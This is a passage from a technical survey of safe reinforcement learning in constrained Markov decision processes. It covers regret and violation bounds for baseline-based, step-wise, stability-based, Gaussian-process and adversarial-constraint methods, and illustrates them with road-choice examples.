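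The term $1/(d\zeta)$ comes from not knowing which new action is safe. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the baseline has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.49. Two other actions each have a reward of 1. One has an expected cost of 0.4 and the other 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The baseline margin is $0.5 - 0.49 = 0.01$, and the Slater margin is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$.

A policy that is safe in both cases can put a total probability of at most $1/6$ on the two unknown actions. Telling a cost of 0.4 from one of 0.7 with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 27 observations, so the agent needs about 160 episodes, and in each episode it loses at least five sixths of the available reward. If the baseline margin is 0.001, the probability falls to about 2% and the agent needs about 1,400 episodes.

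In general, the agent can try the unknown actions on the order of $d/\zeta$ times per episode, and each try yields information of order $\zeta^2$. It therefore gains information of order $d\zeta$ per episode and needs on the order of $1/(d\zeta)$ episodes to find out which action is safe.

These problems have one step, one constraint and three actions, so they involve no dynamics. The agent doesn't know the cost of each action. It is easy to convert them into problems with known costs and unknown dynamics by replacing each expected cost with the probability of reaching a second-step state that costs 1, as on the two roads. But the proof does not show how regret must grow with the number of states or steps. MA-OPS is optimal in its dependence on the margins and $K$, but it may be far from optimal in larger problems.

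The table shows only the dependence on $K$ and the margins:

| Algorithm | Known in advance | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Baseline and its cost | $\sqrt{K}/d + 1/\min\{d,d^2\}$ | None |
| DOPE | Baseline and its cost | $\sqrt{K}/d$ (leading term) | None |
| DOPE+ | Baseline and its cost | $\sqrt{K}/d + 1/d^2$ | None |
| S-OPS, improved analysis | Baseline and an upper bound on its cost | $\sqrt{K}/d$ | None |
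| MA-OPS | Baseline and an upper bound on its cost | $\sqrt{K}/\zeta + 1/(d\zeta)$ | None |
| CV-OPS | Some policy has a positive margin | $\sqrt{K}/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\} + 1/\zeta^4$ | Positive violation of order $1/\zeta^4$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Some policy has margin $d$ | $\sqrt{K}/d$ | Net violation below a constant |

"None" means no constraint violations, with high probability. S-OPS, MA-OPS and CV-OPS allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, while the others assume a fixed reward distribution. The entry for CV-OPS is the original bound, but the improved analysis should reduce its first term to $\sqrt{K}/\zeta$ because CV-OPS runs S-OPS after its search.

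### Too many states to count

All of these algorithms keep a separate count for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a list of sensor readings. Linear function approximation describes each pair by a fixed list of $F$ features and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in them. Experience in one state then provides information about other states with similar features. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm of this kind, by Ding and others, whose regret and violation are of order $FH^3\sqrt{K}$, which does not depend on the number of states.

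That algorithm may break the constraint while it learns. Kitamura and colleagues (2025) study the stricter requirement of satisfying the constraint in every episode in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*. Zuo and Stradi cite it as extending guarantees based on a known baseline to the linear setting. The agent still needs a baseline, because without data it cannot tell from the features which of two unfamiliar roads is dangerous. Such a guarantee also depends on the linear model being accurate. If the features leave out whatever makes a road dangerous, the confidence bounds and the claim of safety can both be wrong.

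### Where the baseline comes from

Stradi and colleagues argue that real applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. A parked car stays within a limit on collisions, and a bidding program that makes no bids spends nothing. However, doing nothing is not always safe, since a car stopped in the middle of a motorway is a hazard and a power station can't simply stop supplying electricity.

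Where doing nothing is unsafe, the baseline may have to come from an existing controller with a long record, and its margin is then an estimate from that record. Suppose the slow road's true hazard probability is 0.08. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.09 takes about 2,000 past trips. Drivers had to make those trips before anyone knew that the road met the budget, so assuming a safe baseline here moves some of the risk to an earlier period instead of removing it.

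An understated margin is fairly harmless because the agent stays safe, though it loses reward by falling back on the baseline more often than necessary. MA-OPS suits this situation because it can find a larger margin.

An overstated margin is more serious for S-OPS. Suppose the driver believes that the slow road has no hazard, but its true hazard probability is 0.08. The shortcut's lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the optimistic candidate always takes the shortcut and has a pessimistic cost of 0.3. The mixing rule sends the driver down the slow road with probability $2/3$, and the true expected cost is

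$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.08 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.2 = 0.12,$$

which is over the budget. With the correct cost of 0.08, the rule would use the slow road 91% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.091.

In general, the excess is at most $\theta$ times the error in the stated cost, so it shrinks as the agent learns enough to stop using the baseline. Total baseline use is at most of order $\sqrt{K}/d$, where $d$ is the stated margin, so the total violation from a wrong margin grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. But much of it can occur early, when the agent relies on the baseline most.

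OptPess-LP fails differently because it checks the baseline against data. Given the same false claim, it keeps the driver on the slow road until that road's inflated cost falls below 0.05. The true cost is 0.08, so this will almost certainly never happen. Every trip is within the budget, but the driver never earns any of the 0.167 units of reward per trip that the best allowed policy would bring. Liu and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to work without knowing the baseline's exact cost.

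If the baseline exceeds the budget, neither algorithm is safe, because OptPess-LP runs the baseline in the first episode and S-OPS runs it most often when data is scarcest.

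## What changes when every step must be safe?

A limit on expected total cost allows occasional disasters, as with the coin-tossing driver, even if the agent meets the limit in every episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that such a limit also lets low-cost steps offset a high-cost one. With a limit of 1, a ten-step trip can incur a cost of 0.1 at every step, or 0 for nine steps and 1 at the tenth. For a robot that must not hit a wall, the second trip is much worse.

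Step-wise constraints instead limit the expected cost of each single action to a threshold $\tau$. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, measure violation as

$$\text{Viol}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[c_h(s_h^k,a_h^k) - \tau\big]_+ ,$$

where $s_h^k$ and $a_h^k$ are the state and action at step $h$ of episode $k$. The clipping happens inside both sums, so neither safe episodes nor safe steps can offset an unsafe one. The sum also follows the path that the agent actually took, so the coin-tossing driver incurs violation on every trip that ends in the hazard.

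In the two-road example with $\tau = 0.5$, the hazard state is forbidden because its cost is 1. Any policy that ever takes the shortcut can end up there, so the only safe policy always takes the slow road, and the best reward falls from 0.5 to 0. In the variant where the slow road leads to the hazard 8% of the time, no safe policy exists.

Whether a step-wise constraint allows the shortcut also depends on how the designer defines the states. Suppose the model has no hazard state and instead represents the hazard as a random cost of taking the shortcut, 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The shortcut's expected cost is then 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the driver may take it every day, even though accidents are equally frequent in both models. A step-wise constraint rules out rare disasters only if the model represents them as separate states.

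### Working backwards from dead ends

An action can be cheap and still be unsafe because of where it may lead. To find the safe actions when the dynamics are known, start after the last step, where every state counts as safe, and work backwards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}_h(s) &= \{a : c_h(s,a) \le \tau \text{ and every } s' \text{ with } P_h(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ is in } \mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}}_{h+1}\},\\
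\mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}}_h &= \{s : \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}_h(s) \text{ is not empty}\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

An action is safe if its cost is within the threshold and every possible next state is safe. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action. The safe states and actions, joined by their possible transitions, form the safe subgraph.

With this recursion, the best action in a state no longer depends on risks in other branches, as it did under the episode budget, so backward induction works again and some deterministic policy is optimal. The recursion also requires less information about the dynamics, because it depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are. But a transition with a probability of one in a million counts as much as a certain one, and an agent that learns from experience may not see the rare transition for a long time.

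Zuo and colleagues test this on a small graph, which we can describe as a choice of roads. The main road gives a total reward of 0.4. The back road gives 0.5, but with probability $p$ it ends at a washed-out bridge, where the driver can only ford the river or reverse up a cliff track. Both actions have an average cost of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.6. Every other action has a cost of 0.2.

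Working backwards, the bridge has no safe action, so it is not a safe state. The back road costs only 0.2 but may lead to the bridge, so it is unsafe too. The driver should always take the main road. A driver who starts with no data has to discover this, and the table gives averages over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes:

| Probability $p$ of reaching the bridge | Trips on the back road | Visits to the bridge | Total violation |
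|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 117 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 230 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.10 | 471 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 932 | 46.5 | 9.3 |

The driver needs about 46 visits to the bridge to establish that both of its exits are over the threshold, no matter how rare those visits are. When visits are rarer, the driver makes the unsafe choice more often, but total violation stays the same because each choice is less likely to do harm. The problem doesn't show up in regret either, because every trip on the back road earns 0.1 more than the best safe policy. In the last row, the driver's regret is about −93.

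A smaller excess over the threshold leads to more total violation. With $p$ fixed at 0.2, reducing the excess at the bridge from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of visits from 26 to 214 and total violation from 7.8 to 21.4. Detecting an excess of $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ visits, and each visit adds $\Delta$ to the violation, so the total grows like $1/\Delta$ as $\Delta$ shrinks.

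### The complexity of ruling out unsafe actions

Zuo and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For an unsafe action, define

$$
\kappa_h(s,a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{(c_h(s,a)-\tau)^2} & \text{if } c_h(s,a) > \tau,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\min_{s' \text{ unsafe}} \frac{\kappa_{h+1}(s')}{P_h(s' \mid s,a)} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

where $\kappa_h(s)$ is the sum of $\kappa_h(s,a)$ over the unsafe actions in $s$. The minimum appears because one dead end is enough to condemn an action, so the agent needs to identify only the easiest one. The identification complexity $\mathcal{C}$ adds up $\kappa_h(s)$ over all the states that safe policies can reach. At the bridge, $\kappa$ is $2/0.2^2 = 50$, so $\mathcal{C} = 50/p$. This gives 125 for the first row of the table and 1,000 for the last, close to the observed numbers of trips.

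Their algorithm, SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), needs no safe policy in advance, although one must exist. In each episode it goes through these steps:

1. Lower each average observed cost by a margin $\sqrt{2\iota/n_h(s,a)}$, where $\iota = \ln(32S^2AHK/\delta)$.
2. Run the backward recursion with these lowered costs and with only the next states observed so far. This gives a set of candidate actions for every state, which with high probability includes all the safe ones.
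3. Run backward induction over the candidates, adding a bonus to rewards that is smaller where observed rewards and future values vary less. In a state without candidates, consider every action.
4. Follow the resulting policy for one episode and record the data.

The cost margin is designed not to depend on the observed variance, because an action whose cost is nearly always 0 but rarely 1 shows no variance until the first bad outcome.

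With high probability, total violation is of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2 .$$

The first term comes from candidate actions whose true cost is over the threshold. Their lowered cost is within it, so the excess is at most twice the margin, and the margins add up to order $\sqrt{K}$, as they did for OptCMDP. The second term comes from transitions the agent has never seen before. Every observed next state of a candidate action has candidates of its own, so only a new transition can take the agent to a state without candidates. There are at most $S^2AH$ such transitions, and each can cause violations for the rest of one episode, adding at most $H$. If every cost above the threshold exceeds it by at least $\Delta$, the first term becomes $SAH/\Delta$, and violation almost stops growing with $K$.

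Some growth is unavoidable without such a gap. For costs that depend only on the state, Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SHK}$, which their earlier algorithm SUCBVI matches.

The regret bound for SVAE is of order

$$\sqrt{SAH\,\min\{\mathbb{V}_\Sigma,\, K\,\text{Var}^*\}} \;+\; S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K,\mathcal{C}\}} \;+\; S^2AH^2 .$$

Here $\text{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of total reward under any safe policy, and $\mathbb{V}_\Sigma$ is the variance the agent encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. The first term comes from learning rewards, and the second comes from ruling out unsafe actions, which can lower or raise reward. Once $K$ is much larger than $\mathcal{C}$, the second term stops growing and the leading rate is at most $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, the same as without constraints.

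Zuo and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid either dependence. Their lower bound for the second term is $\sqrt{SAH\min\{K,\mathcal{C}\}}$, a factor of $H\sqrt{S}$ below the upper bound. With 100 states and 10 steps, that factor is 100, so how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions remains quite uncertain.

The backward recursion made the biggest difference in their experiments. In a five-step problem with a dead end three moves after a tempting first action, SVAE had a total violation of 12 over 10,000 episodes. A version that judged each action only by its own cost reached 1,994, because it kept entering the branch that led to the dead end even after establishing that the dead end had no safe exit. On a five-by-five grid with random slips, SVAE had a smaller advantage over SUCBVI, which uses the same recursion, with a total violation of 1,426 against 1,546.

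The experiments used much smaller margins than the theorems require. On the bridge graph, the cost margin was 0.17 times its theoretical size. At full size, the driver would need about 2,000 visits to the bridge instead of 46. With $p = 0.05$, those visits would take about 40,000 trips, four times the length of the experiment.

### How a constraint can make learning easier

A constraint may forbid actions with random outcomes, which make rewards harder to learn. Zuo and colleagues illustrate this with three risky actions, each leading to one of two equally likely outcomes. The rewards for the two outcomes are 0.4 and 0.4 for the first action, 0.25 and 0.55 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.7 for the third. A fourth action always gives a reward of 0.5. The cost constraint allows the fourth action and only one of the risky ones.

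If the only risky action that is safe yields a reward of 0.4 in either outcome, then $\text{Var}^*$ is 0, although the next state is random. If that action instead yields 0.1 or 0.7, $\text{Var}^*$ is 0.09. In general, the variance due to transitions is at most $\tfrac14 D^2B$, where $B$ is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path and $D$ is the largest difference in future reward between the possible outcomes of one action. When $\text{Var}^*$ is 0, regret grows only polylogarithmically with $K$.

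Adding a step-wise constraint cannot raise $\text{Var}^*$, because it only removes policies from the comparison. Whether learning gets easier overall depends on $\mathcal{C}$, since the agent has to find the safe subgraph before it can benefit from it. In this example, adapting to variance gave SVAE only about half a unit more reward over 10,000 episodes than a version that assumed the largest possible variance.

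### What an agent must know to avoid every unsafe step

SVAE learns about the bridge by visiting it. That is acceptable if the driver can start again the next morning, but not if the car falls into the river. Methods that avoid unsafe steps from the beginning need other information in place of these visits.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, identify two requirements. The learner needs a known safe subgraph to start in, which serves the same purpose as the baseline policy under an expected-cost budget. It also needs a list of the possible next states for every action, though not their probabilities. Without the list, a driver who suspects that the back road might end at the bridge can never take it. If the bridge is intact, avoiding the road adds 0.1 to the regret on every trip, so regret grows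 in proportion to $K$. If the list wrongly omits the bridge, the driver will eventually arrive there.

With both kinds of knowledge, and with costs and transition probabilities that are linear in $F$ known features, their algorithm is safe at every step with high probability. Its regret is of order $FH^3\sqrt{FK}/\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ is a safety margin. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also studies linear problems, but it allows violations and tries to keep them small. According to Zuo and colleagues, it assumes that every state has a safe action, which rules out dead ends like the bridge.

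### Being able to get home

Many exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so it can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can't take off again after a crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return. The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics. An exploration policy is safe at level $\rho$ if there is a return policy that, under this belief, gets the agent home with probability at least $\rho$ after a recall at a random time.

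They set $\rho$ below 1 because in most environments some unlikely sequence of events breaks the system. But once a policy may take some risk, a list of safe actions is no longer enough, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what else the policy does, as it does under an episode budget. In one of their examples, the same action in the same state belongs both to a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and to one that is certain to get stuck.

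The average model can't replace the belief either. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually, although its real chance is 50%.

Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average model but charge each action for its uncertainty:

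$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\}\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ under the belief. For the gate, $\sigma$ is −0.5 per attempt. The average model expects two attempts, so the guaranteed chance of getting home is $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. This is a valid lower bound on the true 50%, but a very cautious one.

The safety guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's belief about the dynamics is. If the agent starts out 99% sure that a gate opens and is wrong, it can satisfy a safety level of 0.95 according to its belief and still get stuck. The belief must also link different states, because otherwise the agent learns nothing about a slope until it is already driving down it.

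### Smooth ground

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume that nearby places are about equally safe. They model the unknown safety function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives each unvisited place a predicted value and a margin of error. The margin is small near earlier measurements and grows with distance. They also assume a limit on how fast the function can change.

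Suppose a rover knows that one spot costs at most 0.3, the threshold is 0.6, and cost changes by at most 0.1 per metre. Then every spot within three metres costs at most 0.6. The SafeMDP algorithm uses this reasoning to identify safe spots. It lets the rover visit a new one only if the rover can reach it from the known safe area and return through other spots identified as safe. Among the visits that could enlarge the safe area, it picks the one whose cost is most uncertain. With high probability, the rover never makes an unsafe move and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

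Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored slopes, and it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The successful run stayed safe, but it used margins of about 1.4 standard deviations, less than the theorem requires, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

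SafeMDP only maps the safe area. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also account for rewards. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the area certified as safe and then looks for the best policy inside it. They prove that this policy is nearly optimal with high probability.

Both methods fail if the ground is rougher than the agent assumes. If cost can change by 0.2 per metre instead of 0.1, a spot three metres away that passed the test may have a cost of 0.9. Both also assume the agent knows exactly where each action leads. A rover that sometimes slips sideways can aim for a certified spot and land on an uncertified one, so these methods address unknown costs more than unknown dynamics.

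### Stability

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) learn the dynamics of systems with continuous states, such as a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Safety here means staying in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy brings the system back to its goal without leaving the set.

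One way to keep every step safe is to use a Lyapunov function $v$, which assigns a height to every state, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step from every state below a certain height leads downhill, the system stays below that height and eventually reaches the goal. With a learned model, even the highest plausible next state must be lower than the current one.

For example, let $v$ be the square of the pendulum's angle. From an angle of 0.5, the model predicts a next angle of 0.4, give or take 0.05, so $v$ decreases even in the worst case, 0.45. From an angle of 1.0, it predicts 0.9, give or take 0.15. The agent can't certify that state yet because the angle could grow to 1.05, which would increase $v$. Experiments inside the certified region may shrink the second margin to 0.05, and the region can then grow. In simulation, the algorithm improved a neural network policy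 in this way without the pendulum ever falling.

The method relies on four assumptions, and each fails in its own way:

- The dynamics and policies must change smoothly. The algorithm checks only a grid of states, so an abrupt change between grid points can make a certified region unsafe.
- The model's margins must cover the true dynamics. If they are too narrow, a step that looks downhill may lead uphill and out of the region.
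- The agent needs a suitable Lyapunov function. A poor one does not make the agent unsafe, but the certified region stays small.
- The initial policy must stabilise the system near the goal. Otherwise even the first experiment can fail.

The grid also limits how many dimensions the system can have. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 points, and a system with six dimensions needs a trillion. Stability alone also doesn't protect anything outside the system. A car that returns smoothly to the middle of its lane may still hit a pedestrian standing there.

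### Recent methods for unknown dynamics

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these ideas, mostly by requiring less knowledge of the dynamics. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) notes that Turchetta and colleagues and Wachi and Sui assume known dynamics. Its method explores when it needs data to keep the system safe, instead of exploring to enlarge the safe region.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the expanding safe set to uncertain nonlinear dynamics. The agent starts in a known safe set, runs only policies that are safe under all plausible dynamics, and collects data where its uncertainty is still above a tolerance. The main theorem is that the agent explores as much as it safely can, up to that tolerance, in bounded time.

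Checking a policy against all plausible dynamics is difficult, as it was for the pessimistic estimate with episode budgets. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the full set with a finite number of models drawn from a Gaussian process and enforces the constraints on each of them. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, so the constraints hold under the true dynamics too. The proof requires a conservative, worst-case number of samples. The paper reports that far fewer gave safe policies in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

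Another way to reduce the burden is to let the agent learn freely and override it only when necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model with a backup policy, computed in advance, that takes over when the agent's next action could be unsafe. It gives a lower bound on the probability of meeting the constraints at all times, but the bound applies only if the backup policy can keep the system safe. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires less. It starts from a linear approximation that some controller can stabilise, and a Gaussian process learns the nonlinear remainder during operation.

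The methods based on Gaussian processes still assume that the dynamics are as smooth as the model assumes. A patch of ice changes, within a metre, how a car responds, and a model fitted to data from dry asphalt would give narrow margins of error on the ice, where its predictions are worst.

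## What if the constraints change during learning?

The methods so far assume that each action's expected cost stays the same in every episode, but it may change. A wireless transmitter, for example, needs more power when its neighbours are busy. Changing costs are much harder to handle than changing rewards. With fixed dynamics and a fixed cost distribution, S-OPS and MA-OPS keep regret to order $\sqrt{K}$ even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

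Let $r_k$ and $c_k$ be the rewards and costs in episode $k$. The natural benchmark is the best single policy that meets the budget on average over the whole run:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_{r_k}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_{c_k}^{\pi} \le \alpha .$$

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that this benchmark cannot be attained in general. If an adversary chooses the costs, no learner can guarantee that regret and net violation both grow more slowly than $K$. They studied a repeated game with no states, so the difficulty does not come from unknown dynamics.

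### Two futures

In the two-road example, suppose the driver makes 1,000 trips and knows that the shortcut leads to the hazard with probability 0.2. The budget is 0.1 per trip, or 100 in total. For the first 500 trips, a hazard costs 1. After that, it costs either 0 or 0.5, and the driver cannot know which.

If the cost of a hazard falls to 0, always taking the shortcut costs $0.2 \times 500 = 100$ over the whole run. That equals the budget, so the benchmark is 1,000 units of reward. If the cost falls only to 0.5, always taking the shortcut costs 150, so the best allowed rate is $2/3$ and the benchmark is 667.

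The driver has to choose a shortcut rate for the first half before finding out. The table assumes the best possible play in the second half, with no net violation:

| Shortcut rate in the first half | Regret if hazards become free | Regret if hazards cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 167 |
| 5/6 | 83 | 83 |
| 2/3 | 167 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 250 | −83 |

A driver who always takes the shortcut uses up the whole budget by halfway, which is right only if hazards then stop adding cost. A driver who saves some of the budget misses reward that the benchmark receives. Exceeding the budget helps a little, since each extra unit of cost adds 10 units of reward in the second future. But for any driver, the regrets in the two futures plus ten times the violation in the second total at least $K/6$, so they can't all grow more slowly than $K$.

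The example in Mannor and colleagues works without a fixed end date. The learner chooses between a bold action, which always earns 1, and a cautious one, which earns 0 or −1. The cautious action always costs −1, and an opponent decides at each step whether the bold one costs 1 or −1. The learner's average cost must not exceed zero. The opponent sets the bold action's cost to 1 until that action's share of the learner's choices has fallen to three quarters. This must happen eventually, because if the cost stayed at 1, the constraint would allow the learner to choose the bold action only half the time. The opponent then sets the cost to −1 for an equally long time. In hindsight, always choosing the bold action would have met the constraint and earned 1 per step, but the learner has earned at most $7/8$ per step. The opponent then repeats the process, so the shortfall recurs.

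### The step that fails

Proofs for changing rewards rely on the best reward in hindsight being a convex function of how often the adversary has made each choice. For a run with two equal halves, convexity means that the best fixed policy for the whole run earns no more than the combined reward from using the best policy for each half. This holds with rewards alone because the fixed policy was also an option in each half.

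When costs change, the best allowed policy for the whole run can earn more than the best allowed policies for each half combined. If hazards stop incurring costs in the second half, the best allowed policy for the first half alone earns 250 and the best for the second half alone earns 500, but the best for the whole run earns 1,000. It exceeds the first half's budget by 50 and offsets this with unused budget from the second half. The driver doesn't find out in time that this budget will be available.

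Mannor and colleagues prove that a learner can attain the closed convex hull of the best reward in hindsight, which is the largest closed convex function that never exceeds it. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more. In the future with free hazards, this lower target is 750, the same reward the driver in the last row of the table earns.

### Settling for a fraction of the reward

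One way around the impossibility is to ask for only part of the best reward. Measure costs relative to the budget and scale them so that the excess always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose some policy stays below the budget by at least $\rho$ in every episode. Now run the reward-maximising policy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe one otherwise. Even in the worst episode, the expected excess is at most

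$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\times 1 \;-\; \frac{1}{1+\rho}\times\rho \;=\; 0 .$$

The mixture is therefore safe in every episode and earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward. Fractional regret measures how far the learner falls short of that fraction of the best reward. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* that a learner can compete with this mixture by moving towards policies that have looked safe so far.

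Germano and others gave the first such guarantee for CMDPs in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023). "Best of both worlds" means that the same algorithm also works when costs come from a fixed distribution, without advance information about which case applies. Stradi and colleagues improve on this in *Beyond Slater's Condition* with WC-OPS, an algorithm for settings where the dynamics are unknown and the agent sees only the costs of its own actions. When costs change arbitrarily, its net violation and its fractional regret, which is measured against a fraction of the best reward possible without constraints, are both of order $\sqrt{K}$.

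WC-OPS gives the newest cost observations more weight when the total observed violation grows too large. While that total stays below a threshold of order $\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ episodes, the algorithm estimates each cost by a plain average. Above the threshold, the newest of $n$ observations gets a weight of $(1+\Gamma)/n$ instead of $1/n$, where $\Gamma$ is the amount by which the violation exceeds the threshold, capped at the threshold itself. With $n = 100$ and $\Gamma = 19$, the newest observation counts for 20% of the estimate instead of 1%. If the cost distribution is fixed, $\Gamma$ stays at zero with high probability.

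The guarantee is weak. The fraction cannot exceed one half, because $\rho$ is at most 1, and is usually much smaller. WC-OPS measures $\rho$ per step, at the worst state and action that the safe policy uses. The slow road's margin of 0.1 over two steps gives $\rho = 0.05$, so the guarantee covers less than 5% of the best unconstrained reward. Choosing by a fair coin flip would earn half of that reward without ever exceeding the budget.

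The threshold is also very high. For a driver who plans a million trips with $\delta = 0.05$, it is more than $1{,}000\sqrt{k}$. By the last trip, it exceeds a million units of cost, which is more than the driver could have incurred, so with the theorem's settings WC-OPS would use plain averages for the whole run.

### A benchmark that is safe in every episode

Another way out is to compare the agent only with policies that meet the budget in every single episode:

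$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_{r_k}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_k}^{\pi} \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } k .$$

Such a policy avoids the earlier problem because it cannot exceed the constraint limits early and compensate later. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this benchmark for CMDPs with unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, OMDPD, has regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ and does not need a Slater margin or a known safe policy.

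OMDPD subtracts a penalty from the reward for any excess over the budget and adjusts its policy gradually. The penalty grows exponentially with the total positive violation so far. The benchmark policy is never penalised, so the penalised reward behaves like an ordinary reward that changes over time, and methods for such rewards apply.

The benchmark can be much less demanding, though, if its policy must be safe in every episode. In both of the driver's futures, a hazard costs 1 in the first half, so such a policy can take the shortcut at most half the time, and the benchmark falls from 1,000 or 667 to 500. A single day with that cost would lower it as much as 500 such days do.

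After each episode, OMDPD also requires the costs of all actions, including those it did not take. This is realistic for published electricity prices but less so for accidents. In the formal setting, rewards come from a fixed distribution. In the simulation of changing costs, Zhu and colleagues drew each episode's costs at random from seven values, so the experiment tests OMDPD on noisy costs rather than costs chosen by an adversary.

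*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a benchmark between these two extremes, one that meets the budget over every window of a chosen length. When the window is one episode, this is the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, and when it is the whole run, it is that of Mannor and colleagues.

The benchmark can also change its policy as the costs change. In *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026), it must be safe in every round but may move, and the regret bound depends on how far. Let $M$ be the total change in the benchmark's action probabilities and $W$ the total change in rewards. Regret is then of order

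$$\min\big\{\sqrt{MK},\; W^{1/3}K^{2/3}\big\},$$

with net violation of order $\sqrt{K}$. No algorithm can improve this regret rate by more than logarithmic factors. The result covers only bandits, assumes that one fixed strategy stays strictly below the budget in every round, and requires the learner to know $M$ and $W$ in advance. Without that knowledge, the regret bound is weaker.

### Bounds that grow with the amount of change

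An agent can keep the original benchmark if the costs don't change too much. In their 2024 paper on non-stationary CMDPs, Stradi and colleagues measure the amount of change by a number $C$, which they call the corruption. For one constraint, the corruption of the costs is

$$C_{\text{cost}} = \min_{c}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s,a} \big|\mathbb{E}[c_k(s,a)] - c(s,a)\big| ,$$

the total distance of the expected costs from the best fixed list of costs. The corruption of the rewards has the same form, and $C$ is the larger of the two. With unknown dynamics, and seeing only the rewards and costs of the agent's own actions, they obtain regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt{K} + C$.

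This does not contradict the impossibility result, because $C$ can be as large as order $K$. In the future where the cost of hazards drops to 0, $C$ is 500 over 1,000 trips, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. If a hazard has cost 1 on 30 unusual days and 0 on all other days, $C$ is 30, which is about $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, so the unusual days do not change the growth rate.

If the agent knows $C$, it can use an optimistic linear program much like OptCMDP's, with wider margins for rewards and costs. Up to constants and logarithms, the margin after $n$ observations is

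$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{C}{n} + \frac{C}{K} .$$

The first term accounts for ordinary noise, the second for the possibility that all the corruption fell on these $n$ observations, and the third for the gap between the fixed list of costs and the average over the whole run. For an action that the agent takes repeatedly, the second term adds up to only about $C\ln K$. If the agent underestimates $C$, the bound on violation still holds, but the program may exclude the best policy.

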